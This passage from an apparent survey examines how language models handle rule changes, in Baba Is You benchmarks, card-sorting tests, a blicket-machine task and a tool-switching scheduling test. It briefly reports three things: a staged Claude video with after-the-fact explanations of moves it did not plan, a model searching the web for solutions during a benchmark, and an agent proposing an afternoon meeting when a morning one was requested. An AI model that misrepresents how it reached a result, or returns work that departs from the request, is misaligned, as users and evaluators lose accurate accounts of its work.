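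TheoryCoder, an earlier system, does separate the rules from the planning. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, designed it to learn a game the way a person might, by forming a theory of how things work and correcting it. The theory is a Python program that predicts what each key press will do, and it serves as the agent's world model. The system works as follows:

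1. People write a few abstract actions in advance. For Baba Is You these include forming a rule and breaking a rule, each with the conditions it needs and the result it should have.
2. The agent makes up to ten random moves. GPT-4o uses the record of these moves to write the first version of the program.
3. A planner combines the abstract actions into an outline, such as forming ROCK IS FLAG and then going to the flag.
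4. A search program tries out key presses in the Python program until it finds some that achieve each part of the outline.
5. The agent carries out the moves. If the outcome differs from the prediction, GPT-4o receives both and repairs the program. If no mismatch explains the failure, the agent tries other abstract actions to discover what the program is missing.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 13 levels of Charity and Togelius's research version of the game, and TheoryCoder won them all with seven calls to GPT-4o. The first program worked until level 5, where the player has to form ROCK IS FLAG. The program predicted that nothing would happen to the rock, but the rock turned into a flag. GPT-4o then added code that checks for the exact phrase ROCK IS FLAG. This code doesn't include the general principle that any object can become any other, so it would not have predicted what WALL IS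 FLAG does.

Level 11 took four repairs. The player has to push a rock into goop, which destroys both and clears a path. GPT-4o's first repair removed the rock and left the goop in place. The second removed the goop when Baba touched it. The third changed something irrelevant about the flag, and the fourth made the rock and the goop disappear together. With the finished program, TheoryCoder also won all 40 levels of Baba Is AI without further learning.

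For comparison, the researchers asked o1 to produce the moves itself, with up to six attempts per level and a record of what its earlier attempts had done. It won 8 of the 13 levels. They then gave it the correct program for the game and an outline of the winning plan, and it won 9. At least in the four levels it still failed, the problem was turning a plan into key presses. This is a good reason to doubt that semantic inertia causes most of the losses on BabaBench when a model produces the moves itself.

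People write TheoryCoder's abstract actions, as well as a file for each level that describes its starting position and goal in the same abstract terms, so the system does not have to work out the objective itself. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance on hand-written abstractions the system's main limitation. It introduces a successor, TheoryCoder-2, that learns the abstractions, but tests it on mazes, Sokoban and similar games whose rules stay fixed.

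Xu and colleagues ran their own implementation of TheoryCoder on BabaBench, again with GPT-4o. It won 24.4%, 13.3% and 8.0% of levels in the three tiers with a single call and no repairs, and 62.2%, 53.3% and 52.0% with repairs. In the two harder tiers, a 2024 model that could test its understanding of the rules did far better than Gemini 3 Pro acting directly.

### Training on identical boards with opposite rules

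Because testing and repairing a program takes time, Xu and colleagues wanted a model that writes the correct program at the first attempt. In their method, Code-Grounded Vistas, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 examples arranged in pairs. Both examples in a pair show the same board, but their rules contradict each other. For instance, one has the active rule WALL IS STOP, so the correct program makes walls block movement, while the other has WALL IS PASS, so the correct program lets objects through walls.

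Write *v* for the board, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ for the two sets of rules, and *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ for the two correct programs. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

*L* = −log P(*c*⁺ | *v*, *r*⁺) − λ log P(*c*⁻ | *v*, *r*⁻).

Each term is small when the model gives the correct program a high probability. The researchers set λ to 2, so errors on the second example of a pair count double.

The pairs help by keeping the loss high for a model that ignores the rules. In a simplified case, such a model chooses between the two programs by looking only at the board. Since the board is the same in both examples, the model must give *c*⁺ the same probability *p* each time and *c*⁻ the probability 1 − *p*. Its loss is −log *p* − 2 log(1 − *p*), which has a minimum of about 1.91 at *p* = 1/3. A model that reads the rules can bring the loss down to 0. Without the pairs, if walls blocked movement in nearly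 every training example, a model could get close to 0 by always writing that walls block movement.

During play, the fine-tuned model is one part of a loop:

1. The system reads the active rules off the board.
2. The model writes a program that predicts the next board and checks for a win.
3. A search program uses it to look for a winning sequence of moves, examining up to 2,000 positions.
4. The agent carries out the moves. When the rules change, the model writes a new program, unless the system has stored one for the same rules. Stored programs made about 85% of the rewrites unnecessary.

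| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing code without fine-tuning | 13.3% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| TheoryCoder with GPT-4o | 62.2% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on opposite rules | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for the method. Training on opposite rules led to two more wins than ordinary fine-tuning in tier 1, and seven more in each of the other tiers. The gain is larger where the rules matter most, as expected from the argument about the loss, although seven levels out of 45 or 50 is not many.

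Xu and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning in general mainly improves inhibition, because it helped more in tier 2 than in tier 1. They base this on a comparison between their fine-tuned 7B model and Gemini 3 Pro writing code. Comparing the 7B model with itself before fine-tuning gives the opposite result, since ordinary fine-tuning raised its score by 76 points in tier 1 and 49 in tier 2. The model must have mostly learned how to write a working program for this game.

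The paper also claims that code helps because a computer can run it. To test this, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules in four formats. In tier 2, it won 13.3% of levels with ordinary language, 26.7% with a formal planning language, 31.1% with code and 40.0% with a plain table of rules. It therefore won four more levels with the table, which can't be run, than with code. In tier 3, it won four more with code than with the table (28.0% against 20.0%). The paper still concludes that being able to run the code is what matters, largely because the fine-tuned system scored 75.6%. But that system also had special training, so its score doesn't show how much the format helped.

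The fine-tuned model won almost as often on new material within the game as on familiar kinds of levels, so it had evidently not just memorised the boards. Its win rate was 76.4% on levels like those in its training data, 74.3% on 30 new layouts, and 72.4% on levels with rules that were not in that data, such as WATER IS PUSH and WALL IS MELT.

The sample program that Xu and colleagues print helps to explain this. The rules appear only in lists at the top, which record which symbols are YOU, STOP, WIN and so on. The rest of the code uses these lists and never mentions walls or lava. If all the model's programs look like this, its main task is to copy each active rule into the right list, which a short conventional script could also do. In that case, the tier 2 score shows that a model can learn to pass a strange rule faithfully to a search program, but not whether it would choose good moves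 under that rule by itself.

### Levels where the rules must shift

Tier 3 comes closest to testing how an agent responds when the rules change during play. But the player makes the changes, and a model that acts directly chooses all its moves in advance, as in Cloos and colleagues' test. Scores of 8% to 12% therefore reflect how well the models predicted the effects of their own moves, not whether they would notice a change.

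The levels also need longer plans than tier 2 levels do. The direct players won so few levels that their tier 3 scores are hardly distinguishable from their tier 2 scores. Gemini 3 Pro won six of 45 levels in tier 2 and five of 50 in tier 3, while o1-preview won five in tier 2 and six in tier 3.

Xu and colleagues say that TheoryCoder levels off in tier 3, probably because errors build up as it repairs its program, while their own method remains robust. Their method did win more levels, but TheoryCoder's score fell by only one point between tiers 2 and 3, compared with 14 points for the model trained on opposite rules. If errors do build up in TheoryCoder, they had little effect on its score here.

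The paper illustrates this tier with a change that makes walls passable and then solid again. This change also keeps the win condition the same, so an agent can pursue one goal throughout. The fine-tuned system would probably cope with a new win condition too, because it works out which objects are WIN from the current board each time the rules change, and so has no earlier goal to carry over. A language model that plays move by move, with its past moves and successes still in its context, might keep pursuing an earlier goal, but BabaBench does not test such a model.

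## Playing the original Baba Is You, 2025 to 2026

Teikari designed the commercial game's levels for people, and many need longer plans than the levels in the simplified copies used in most earlier studies. In mid-2025, most language models that researchers tested on the commercial game could not get past the second level. By August 2026, four models had each solved 22 of the 23 levels in the game's first two stages.

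### Stuck on the second level

The first level requires no rule changes. Baba can push the rocks in the way, so pressing right eight times wins. In July 2025, *Baba is Eval* found that Claude 4 could reliably solve only this level. (Migdał and Grabowski identify the model as Claude Sonnet 4.) On later levels, the model had trouble with almost every subtask, including keeping track of the win condition and recognising that a game was already lost. *Baba is Eval* gives no counts, so it is unclear which of these problems caused the most failures.

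A video at the top of *Baba is Eval* shows Claude solving the second level, "Where do I go?", but the developer admits staging it. Claude followed a tutorial that listed every move, and afterwards gave its own reasons for the moves. A model's explanation of a win is therefore poor evidence that it planned the win.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, tested 12 models on the level "Where do I go?", three times each. The prompt listed the active rules. A run scored 20 points for breaking WALL IS STOP, 40 for also making a WIN rule, and 100 for winning. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 46.7, and no other model averaged more than 20.

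Because so few scores are possible, the individual runs can be worked out from the averages and standard deviations. An average of 73.3 means two wins and one run that only broke WALL IS STOP, since (100 + 100 + 20) / 3 = 73.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won one run and only broke the rule in the other two. Across all 36 runs there were five wins, and no run ended on 40 points, so every model that made a WIN rule went on to reach the target. Making the rule seems to have been much harder than acting on it, though five wins is a small sample and the models could see the new target in the list of active rules.

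The 20 points for breaking WALL IS STOP are weaker evidence of understanding. Park and colleagues read the reasoning of the models that got no further and found that these models often hadn't realised the rule had to be broken, and had mostly broken it by accident. Some models occasionally planned to build FLAG IS WIN at suitable coordinates, but then pushed the blocks out of line.

### A tool that tracks the win condition

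In May 2026, the developer of *Baba is Agent* gave eight models one run at each of the eight introductory levels, with a limit of 20 minutes per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 solved seven and Claude Opus 4.7 solved five. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It solved four. (The developer's summary says five, but the notes on individual levels record four failures.)

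Some of these levels require counterintuitive rules like those in BabaBench's second tier. The player has to make lava pushable in "Volcano" and take control of the walls in "Off Limits". Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 solved both levels, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved "Off Limits" just within the time limit.

In the last level, "Grass Yard", grass blocks the player's way, and the walls that appear to surround the level are only scenery. The player has to build FLAG IS WIN across BABA IS YOU so that the two rules share one IS block. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this, while GPT-5.5 gave up. Most of the failed runs in the test reached a limit on time or output length, so they provide little evidence of which goal the model was pursuing.

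The `game_insights` tool helped the models with the goal itself by reporting the rules and any path to a win. In the notation used earlier, it computes *R*(*s*) and finds any route to a state in *W*(*R*(*s*)).

Suppose a model playing "Where do I go?" accidentally forms the rule WALL IS WIN but still identifies only flags as winning objects. If it calls the tool and follows the path, it will walk to a wall and win without having detected the change. A second tool, `shortest_path`, plans a route to any chosen cell around objects that the current rules make STOP or DEFEAT, so the model doesn't have to identify those either.

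The tools did not solve the levels by themselves. MiniMax M2.7 called `game_insights` 43 times and solved only the first level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called it seven times. When no WIN rule is active, the tool cannot return a path, and the model must decide which rule to make. But a single call just after the model completes a rule could be enough to identify the new target. The developer didn't repeat the runs without the tool, so the results do not show how much it helped.

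### BabaIsBench

In July 2026, Migdał and Grabowski introduced *BabaIsBench* from Quesma, a company that publishes benchmarks for AI agents. They built the benchmark by copying the levels and logic from the game's files. Despite the title *Baba Is Solved*, they tested models only on the first two stages, "The Intro" and "The Lake". They say the title is a play on words.

The model plays by typing commands. For example, `baba rrd` moves right twice and then down, and the reply lists what changed on the board. Other commands undo moves, restart the level or print the whole board again, but none computes a route to the target.

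Each model had three attempts of up to an hour at each of the eight introductory levels, for 24 attempts in total. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 won all 24. Migdał and Grabowski's follow-up, *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, reports that Claude Opus 5 also won all 24. Migdał's *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports the same result for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. Claude Sonnet 5 won 16 of its 24 attempts, and the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro won seven.

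These repeated attempts also show that a single run is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a level. GPT-5.5 had given up on "Grass Yard" in *Baba is Agent* but solved it in all three attempts here, with more time and no route-finding tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved every level in *Baba is Agent* but failed two of its 24 attempts here.

Migdał and Grabowski changed the harness before the second stage. They had used Terminus-2 for all models, but found that it discarded a model's reasoning after each command, so the model had to work through the puzzle again every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same fault in tests on another set of puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in those tests rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories.

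For "The Lake", most of the models in the July test ran in coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while the Gemini models used a repaired Terminus-2. Migdał and Grabowski also removed the one-hour limit and, to save money, gave each model only one attempt per level.

Their July post lists 14 levels in this stage, but Migdał's August table has 15 (13 numbered levels and two bonus levels), so the July post seems to have missed one. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have 13 solved levels in the July post and 14 in the August table, while GLM-5.2 has ten and 11. In both posts, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fail only the bonus level "Sunken Temple", so the best score is 14 out of 15. The table below shows ten of the 14 models in the August results.

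| Model | Levels solved, of 15 | Total time | Levels not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 2 h 36 min | Sunken Temple |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 6 h 46 min | Sunken Temple |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 9 h 11 min | Sunken Temple |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 9 h 16 min | Sunken Temple |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 8 h 57 min | Crab Storage, Sunken Temple |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 20 h 16 min | Submerged Ruins, Sunken Temple |
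| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 | 22 h 7 min | Crab Storage, Sunken Temple |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 9 h 7 min | Icy Waters, Crab Storage, Sunken Temple |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | 24 h 57 min | Crab Storage, Submerged Ruins, Sunken Temple |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5 h 58 min | Seven levels |

Each model had one attempt per level, so a difference of one or two levels could easily be luck. Claude Opus 4.8 failed "Icy Waters", the first level of the stage, but solved "Submerged Ruins", which several other models failed.

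"Submerged Ruins" also shows how a rule change can reverse an object's role. *Baba is Eval* prints the level's starting board, where the blocks FLAG, IS and DEFEAT run down one column, so touching the flag destroys Baba. The next column contains IS and WIN with no noun above them, and the CRAB block is immediately to the left of FLAG.

If Baba pushes CRAB one cell to the right, FLAG moves with it, and the two columns then read CRAB IS DEFEAT and FLAG IS WIN. This one move turns the flag from a hazard into the target and makes the two crabs between Baba and the flag deadly. A player who kept avoiding the flag could not win under these rules.

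The developer's solution to this level takes 162 moves. Eight of the 14 models in Migdał's table solved the level, which required them to complete a WIN rule because none is active at the start.

Migdał and Grabowski also compared the models with a person by timing a recording of the streamer Vinny, who played the game live on the day of its release. Vinny was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. He finished most levels in under three minutes and solved the bonus level that neither model had solved.

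The comparison uses only one person, Vinny, who played the levels in order and could learn from each one, whereas the models started every level from scratch. It may also be out of date. No results on these levels seem to have appeared since August 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, though fewer actions do not necessarily mean less time.

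### Remembered solutions

Solutions to the main game are available online, so a model could win a level by remembering a walkthrough from its training data. Migdał and Grabowski had Claude Fable 5 check all 522 winning runs for signs of this. The prompts never named the game or the level, but models recognised Baba Is You from the board. A model recalled a walkthrough in only one winning run. That walkthrough was for the wrong level and did not fit the board, and the model then won by ordinary search.

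Gemini 3.5 Flash made a similar mistake. When it was stuck on the level "Jelly Throne", it misidentified the level as "Prison", applied the solution to "Prison", and lost. It relied on a familiar solution even though it had the positions of the objects and words in the current level.

This is closer to semantic inertia than to perseveration, although a whole remembered solution misled the model, rather than the usual meaning of a word. The winning run began with the same kind of false memory, so a model can still win after one if it checks the board again when the remembered moves do not fit.

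The audit covers only wins, so it cannot show how often false memories led to losses. It could also miss a model that remembered a solution without mentioning it. In addition, Fable 5 was partly judging its own runs. The time models needed is another reason to doubt that they already knew the answers. Claude Opus 5, for example, took 45 minutes to solve "Two Doors". Migdał found no signs of remembered solutions in the August runs either.

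Models could also have looked up solutions during play, since the test environment had network access, but none tried. MiniMax M3 considered searching but assumed it was offline. Gemini 3.6 Flash had searched the web when Migdał first ran it through a Google account, which made some of those runs quick. Migdał and Grabowski then ran it with Terminus-2 instead.

General knowledge of the game did help. Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled that the player wins immediately when an object is both YOU and WIN. The models therefore didn't have to discover how the game works, even when they had to solve a level themselves.

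### Planning a change and noticing one

Most of these levels require a model to predict what a new rule would do, push the right blocks to form it, and then use it to win. In 2024, the models that Cloos and colleagues tested mostly failed when they had to change and combine rules. The best models of 2026 do this reliably on the introductory levels and usually on the second stage. The BabaIsBench scores are the stronger evidence for this improvement because the benchmark's commands do not include a path to the winning object.

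But a model can foresee a rule change and so never have to notice it. Claude Fable 5 averaged six turns per introductory attempt, and each turn could contain many moves. It could push FLAG IS WIN together and walk to the flag in a single command, before seeing the board with the new rule. Migdał and Grabowski saw Claude models try to solve whole levels in their reasoning without making any moves. Fable 5's only failure in the July test of "The Lake" happened when it did this and exceeded its reasoning limit.

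Other models explored far more, sometimes with little benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 111 turns in the introductory levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 1,870 tool calls on one level it never solved, and Migdał and Grabowski describe it as looping without progress. This looks like perseveration, but it is unclear from the posts whether the model was still pursuing an outdated goal or had the right goal and kept trying plans that failed.

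The way BabaIsBench presents the levels also keeps a model from forming habits on earlier ones. A person who plays them in order may have won the second and third levels with FLAG IS WIN before reaching the fourth, "Out of Reach", where the flag is a decoy. A model that starts the fourth level from scratch has no earlier wins in its context to mislead it. The original Terminus-2 harness may have weakened habits further by discarding reasoning, since a model that has to work out the puzzle again every turn is less likely to keep following an old plan.

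High scores on the original game therefore show that a model can plan with rules it is able to change, but not that it would notice if someone else changed them. An experimenter could test this on the same levels by replacing FLAG IS WIN with ROCK IS WIN while the model is heading for the flag, then recording its next few moves. None of the published tests on the original game does this.

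## Card sorting and other tests with silent rule switches

Psychologists have tested how people respond to unannounced rule changes since the 1940s, mostly with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test requires almost no planning, so a poor score is better evidence than a lost level of Baba Is You that someone missed a rule change or could not work out the new rule. Language models' scores have ranged from close to chance to slightly above people's, depending largely on whether the models were allowed to reason before answering.

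### A short run of trials

Four key cards stay visible throughout the test. The participant receives other cards one at a time and matches each to a key card by colour, shape or number. The experimenter says only "right" or "wrong", never which rule applies, and switches the rule without warning after a fixed number of right answers in a row.

Suppose the key cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and the rule switches after five correct sorts in a row. A participant has sorted four cards correctly by colour.

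| Trial | Rule in force | Card to sort | Participant sorts by | Feedback | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Colour | Three red circles | Colour | Right | Correct, and the rule then switches |
| 6 | Shape | One green circle | Colour | Wrong | First informative error |
| 7 | Shape | Two yellow triangles | Colour | Wrong | Perseverative error |
| 8 | Shape | Four red crosses | Number | Wrong | Reasonable guess |
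| 9 | Shape | Three blue stars | Number | Wrong | Repeat of a failed guess |
| 10 | Shape | One yellow star | Shape | Right | Correct |

The participant could have avoided the error on trial 6 only by luck, because nothing had yet shown that colour no longer worked. On trial 7 the participant had that information but still sorted by colour.

Participants can't detect the switch from a card that the old and new rules sort the same way. If the card on trial 6 had been one green star, both colour and shape would have matched it to the two green stars, so the participant would have heard "right" and learned nothing about the new rule.

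### Counting the errors

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) define a perseverative response as a choice that follows a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last switch. The rate is the number of these responses divided by the number of trials on which feedback has ruled out at least one rule. In the run above, trials 7 to 10 meet that condition and the responses on trials 7 and 9 are perseverative, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

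This definition is broader than the usual one, which counts only returns to the rule that used to be correct. The usual definition would exclude trial 9, because number had never been the rule. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, count every error that follows the previous rule, including the unavoidable one on trial 6. They would also count two errors in this run, but on trials 6 and 7.

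Failure to maintain set means failing to keep following a rule after finding it. Haznitrama and colleagues count a rule as acquired after three right answers in a row, and define the failure rate as the share of later answers under that rule that are wrong. If the participant above sorted trials 10 to 12 by shape and trial 13 by colour, trial 13 would be a failure to maintain set. It would also be a perseverative response, since trial 6 had ruled out colour.

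The overall score is the average of the scores for all the rules. A completed rule scores 5/*g*, where *g* is the number of trials the participant needed to get five right in a row, and an unfinished rule scores 0. A participant who guesses the first of six rules at once and makes one error after each switch scores (1 + 5 × 5/6) / 6 = 0.861, so a score of about 0.8 is close to the practical maximum.

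### Answering at once or reasoning first

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, April 2025) reports that six open models sorted cards far less accurately than people. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each sorted 102 cards, described in text, under 30 differently worded prompts. They were right 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. A model that always sorted by the same feature would have been right about a third of the time.

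Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule. The models did not improve as a rule stayed in force longer, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

A month later, Hao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match or beat people. They gave each model 64 cards and switched the rule after ten right answers in a row. The cards were either pictures or text descriptions, and the models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. They ran every condition ten times. Thirty people took a web version with pictures. The ranges below cover the three models, and the shares of right answers are calculated from the published error counts.

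| Condition | Rules completed | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Models, answering at once, pictures | 0.1–0.2 | 35–57% |
| Models, answering at once, text | 0.3–0.5 | 37–39% |
| Models, reasoning first, pictures | 2.5–4.8 | 69–85% |
| Models, reasoning first, text | 4.6–5.0 | 84–87% |
| People, pictures | 4.7 | 85% |

The two studies agree when the conditions match. Without reasoning, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 37% to 39% of the text cards right, well within the range de Langis and colleagues found for much smaller models. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from whether the models reasoned, rather than which models were tested.

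De Langis and colleagues intentionally excluded reasoning. They argue that people spend only about a second on each card, so the test measures automatic rather than deliberate thinking. That makes the comparison fair for people who have to hurry, but less relevant to agents, which usually reason before they act.

The number of perseverative errors can be misleading on its own. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered immediately, it averaged 15.9 with text and 3.1 with pictures, but it completed a rule in only one of its ten runs with pictures, so it rarely had an old rule to return to. When it reasoned about text cards, it averaged 6.3, compared with 6.9 for people, and about five of its errors were the unavoidable first errors after a switch.

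The wording of the instructions also affects scores. In their main tests, Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would always depend on a single feature. Without that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. Much of the two weaker models' flexibility depended on instructions that narrowed the possible rules.

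### Harder cards and newer models

Models can fail these tests even with reasoning turned on. In March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models with reasoning on and found both near-perfect scores and near-total failures. Their easy level has the usual three rules, each used twice. The hard level adds background colour as a fourth rule, so there are eight rules to complete instead of six. In one version of the hard level, only the first card after a switch is ambiguous, and in another, all the later cards are. The published scores combine these versions, so they do not show how much ambiguity lowers performance.

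The table gives results for five models at the hard level. "Persev." is the rate of perseverative responses, and "lost" is the rate of failure to maintain set.

| Model | Text: score | Persev. | Lost | Pictures: score | Persev. | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0% | 0% | 0.794 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.773 | 1% | 0% | 0.710 | 7% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.825 | 1% | 0% | 0.077 | 42% | 38% |
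| GLM-4.5V | 0.309 | 68% | 0% | 0.083 | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.233 | 51% | 48% | 0.071 | 79% | 50% |

Eleven people scored 0.792 with text and 0.737 with pictures, so GPT-5 was slightly ahead of them on both.

GLM-4.5V's text result is the clearest case of perseveration in the table. The model found the first rule in about seven trials and never lost a rule it had learned, but it kept returning to rules that feedback had ruled out and completed only three of the eight. Qwen3-VL-235B also returned to rejected rules, and it lost rules it had learned.

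Grok 4.1 Fast's sharp drop in performance on pictures probably has a different cause, since it handled the same switches almost perfectly in text. The researchers infer which rule a model is following from the card it chooses, so a model that misreads a picture can seem to return to an old rule.

Having to remember earlier trials is only part of the difficulty. The models always had access to their earlier choices and the feedback, whereas people normally have to remember them. When Haznitrama and colleagues showed people the history too, people's average over all four conditions rose only from 0.782 to 0.838, because they still had to work out the rule. The models in de Langis and colleagues' test also had access to the whole conversation and still failed.

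Models did somewhat better with notes that listed which features each recent choice had matched and whether the choice was right. The improvement on hard picture cards fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Such notes leave the model with less reasoning to do, since they turn a list of card numbers into a list of tested rules.

### A machine that changes its rule

In card sorting, the participant chooses from a few known rules, but an agent in a new environment often has to discover what the rules are about and decide which experiments to run. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested this with a task from research on children. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent adds or removes objects one at a time, watches the machine, and finally says which objects are blickets and whether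 lighting the machine takes all of them or any one of them.

At first, the machine lit up only when two of the five objects, say A and B, were on it together. After it lit up a set number of times (three in the main tests), the rule silently changed. In the easier version, C alone was now enough. In the harder version, the machine needed C, D and E together. An agent that answered after the change had to give the new rule.

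All three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only a description of the task. The second also had a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, then verify the answer. The third had the plan and a set of monitors, run by a smaller model, which could send it messages such as "The causal rule appears to have changed," so for this agent the change was no longer really silent. Alderete, Benthall and two co-authors work at Amigo AI, the company whose design they were testing.

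Each agent had 50 episodes, with up to 75 actions in each. With the easier rule, agents gave the right answer in 247 of the 252 episodes in which they lit the machine at least once after the change. Their results differed more with the harder rule.

| Agent | Answered before the change | Changed, but never lit again | Lit again, right answer | Lit again, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
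| With plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

None of the agents that lit the machine again gave the old rule. The eight wrong answers from the agent with only a description each named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine does light it under the new rule, so this agent had evidently noticed the change but failed to narrow down the cause. The plan helped with this, raising the share of right answers in this group from 73% to 94%.

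The episodes in which the machine never lit again all ended in a wrong answer, and they are harder to interpret. Alderete and colleagues treat them as a trap rather than a failure of reasoning, because the agent's last success triggered the change and the agent answered before seeing any sign of it. But they classify episodes by how often the machine lit up, so the same group would include an agent that tried A and B again, saw the machine stay dark and still answered "A and B".

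Some agents may well have done this. The monitor for rule changes is supposed to act when a combination that used to work stops working. It reduced these episodes from 14 to three, so unless it often acted too early, the agents had probably seen such failures. The fact that none of the remaining agents gave the old answer is therefore weaker evidence against perseveration than it looks, because they had all seen the machine light up under the new rule.

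Alderete and colleagues also found that the monitor had acted in every episode where the agent with monitors adapted correctly, and they call its action necessary for adapting. It may be necessary for that agent, but the agent with only a description adapted in 22 episodes without the monitor.

### Tools that quietly stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) uses a silent rule switch in an office task, arranging meetings. The agent can look for free times with 15 tools that do the same job under different names. The tools are split into three groups of five. Only one group works at a time, and the working group changes without notice. Calling a tool from another group returns only a failure message.

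A session lasts 90 turns, each with a new request. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B from turn 16. After turn 40, the session splits into three copies: B keeps working, A works again, or C works for the first time. The copies that switched to A or C each split into three again after turn 65. Because the copies have the same history up to the split, comparing them isolates the effect of the change. Ye ran 16 such sessions with each of four models.

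The results below are for turns 41 to 65. A task counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool for finding times, gathered the other information it needed, and did nothing the user had not asked for, such as sending an email. A run counted as settled on B if at least 80% of its searches in turns 36 to 40 used B.

| Model | Tasks completed, B still working | Tasks completed, C now working | Searches that used C after the change | Runs settled on B beforehand |
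|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 25% | 2 of 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 40% | 12 of 16 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 17% | 2 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 23% | 10 of 16 |

The change to C reduced every model's completion rate, but for different reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had often settled on B. When they missed C in those runs, they went back to B 100% and 93% of the time, respectively, which is perseveration in the strict sense. MiMo-V2.5 had rarely settled on B. Ye concludes that its difficulty was in forming a habit that fitted the feedback, not in giving one up.

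GPT-5.5 usually found C but kept calling other groups alongside it. In a smaller test with six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 did the same and completed 99% of tasks. This behavior greatly lowers Ye's main score, which multiplies together the shares of searches that used the working group after each change. An agent that splits its searches evenly between a working group and a broken one after each of three changes scores 0.5³ = 0.125, even if it completes every task. Calling several groups is wasteful, but it is a sensible precaution when tools can fail without warning.

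It may also reflect what the agent believes the tools are for. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

An agent that misses a switch can still finish something resembling the task, which gives it less reason to keep looking for a working tool. In one published run, DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed with A through both changes. Its searches failed, but the tool for comparing time zones had also returned some free times. The user had asked for a morning meeting, but the agent drafted an email proposing 1:30 in the afternoon.

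When Ye replaced the bare failure message with one that called the tool temporarily unavailable, the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro barely changed, though each had only four or five runs. An instruction to reuse whatever worked last, switch groups after a failure and avoid mixing groups raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly changed the scores of MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Part of GPT-5.5's gain must come from no longer calling extra groups.

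The switch changes the means of reaching the user's goal but not the goal itself (*T* but not *W* in the earlier notation). An agent that keeps calling a broken tool is sticking to a method, which does not show that it would also stick to an outdated goal.

### Does the model know the test?

The card-sorting test is famous for its hidden rule switch. A model that has read about the test could expect the rule to change before seeing any evidence, so a high score might not predict how it would respond to a change it had no reason to expect.

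Haznitrama and colleagues name the test in their prompt, tell the model that an error may mean the rule has changed, and instruct it to keep using the same feature until it makes an error. The high scores they report show that a model can find a new rule when it is told that the rule may change.

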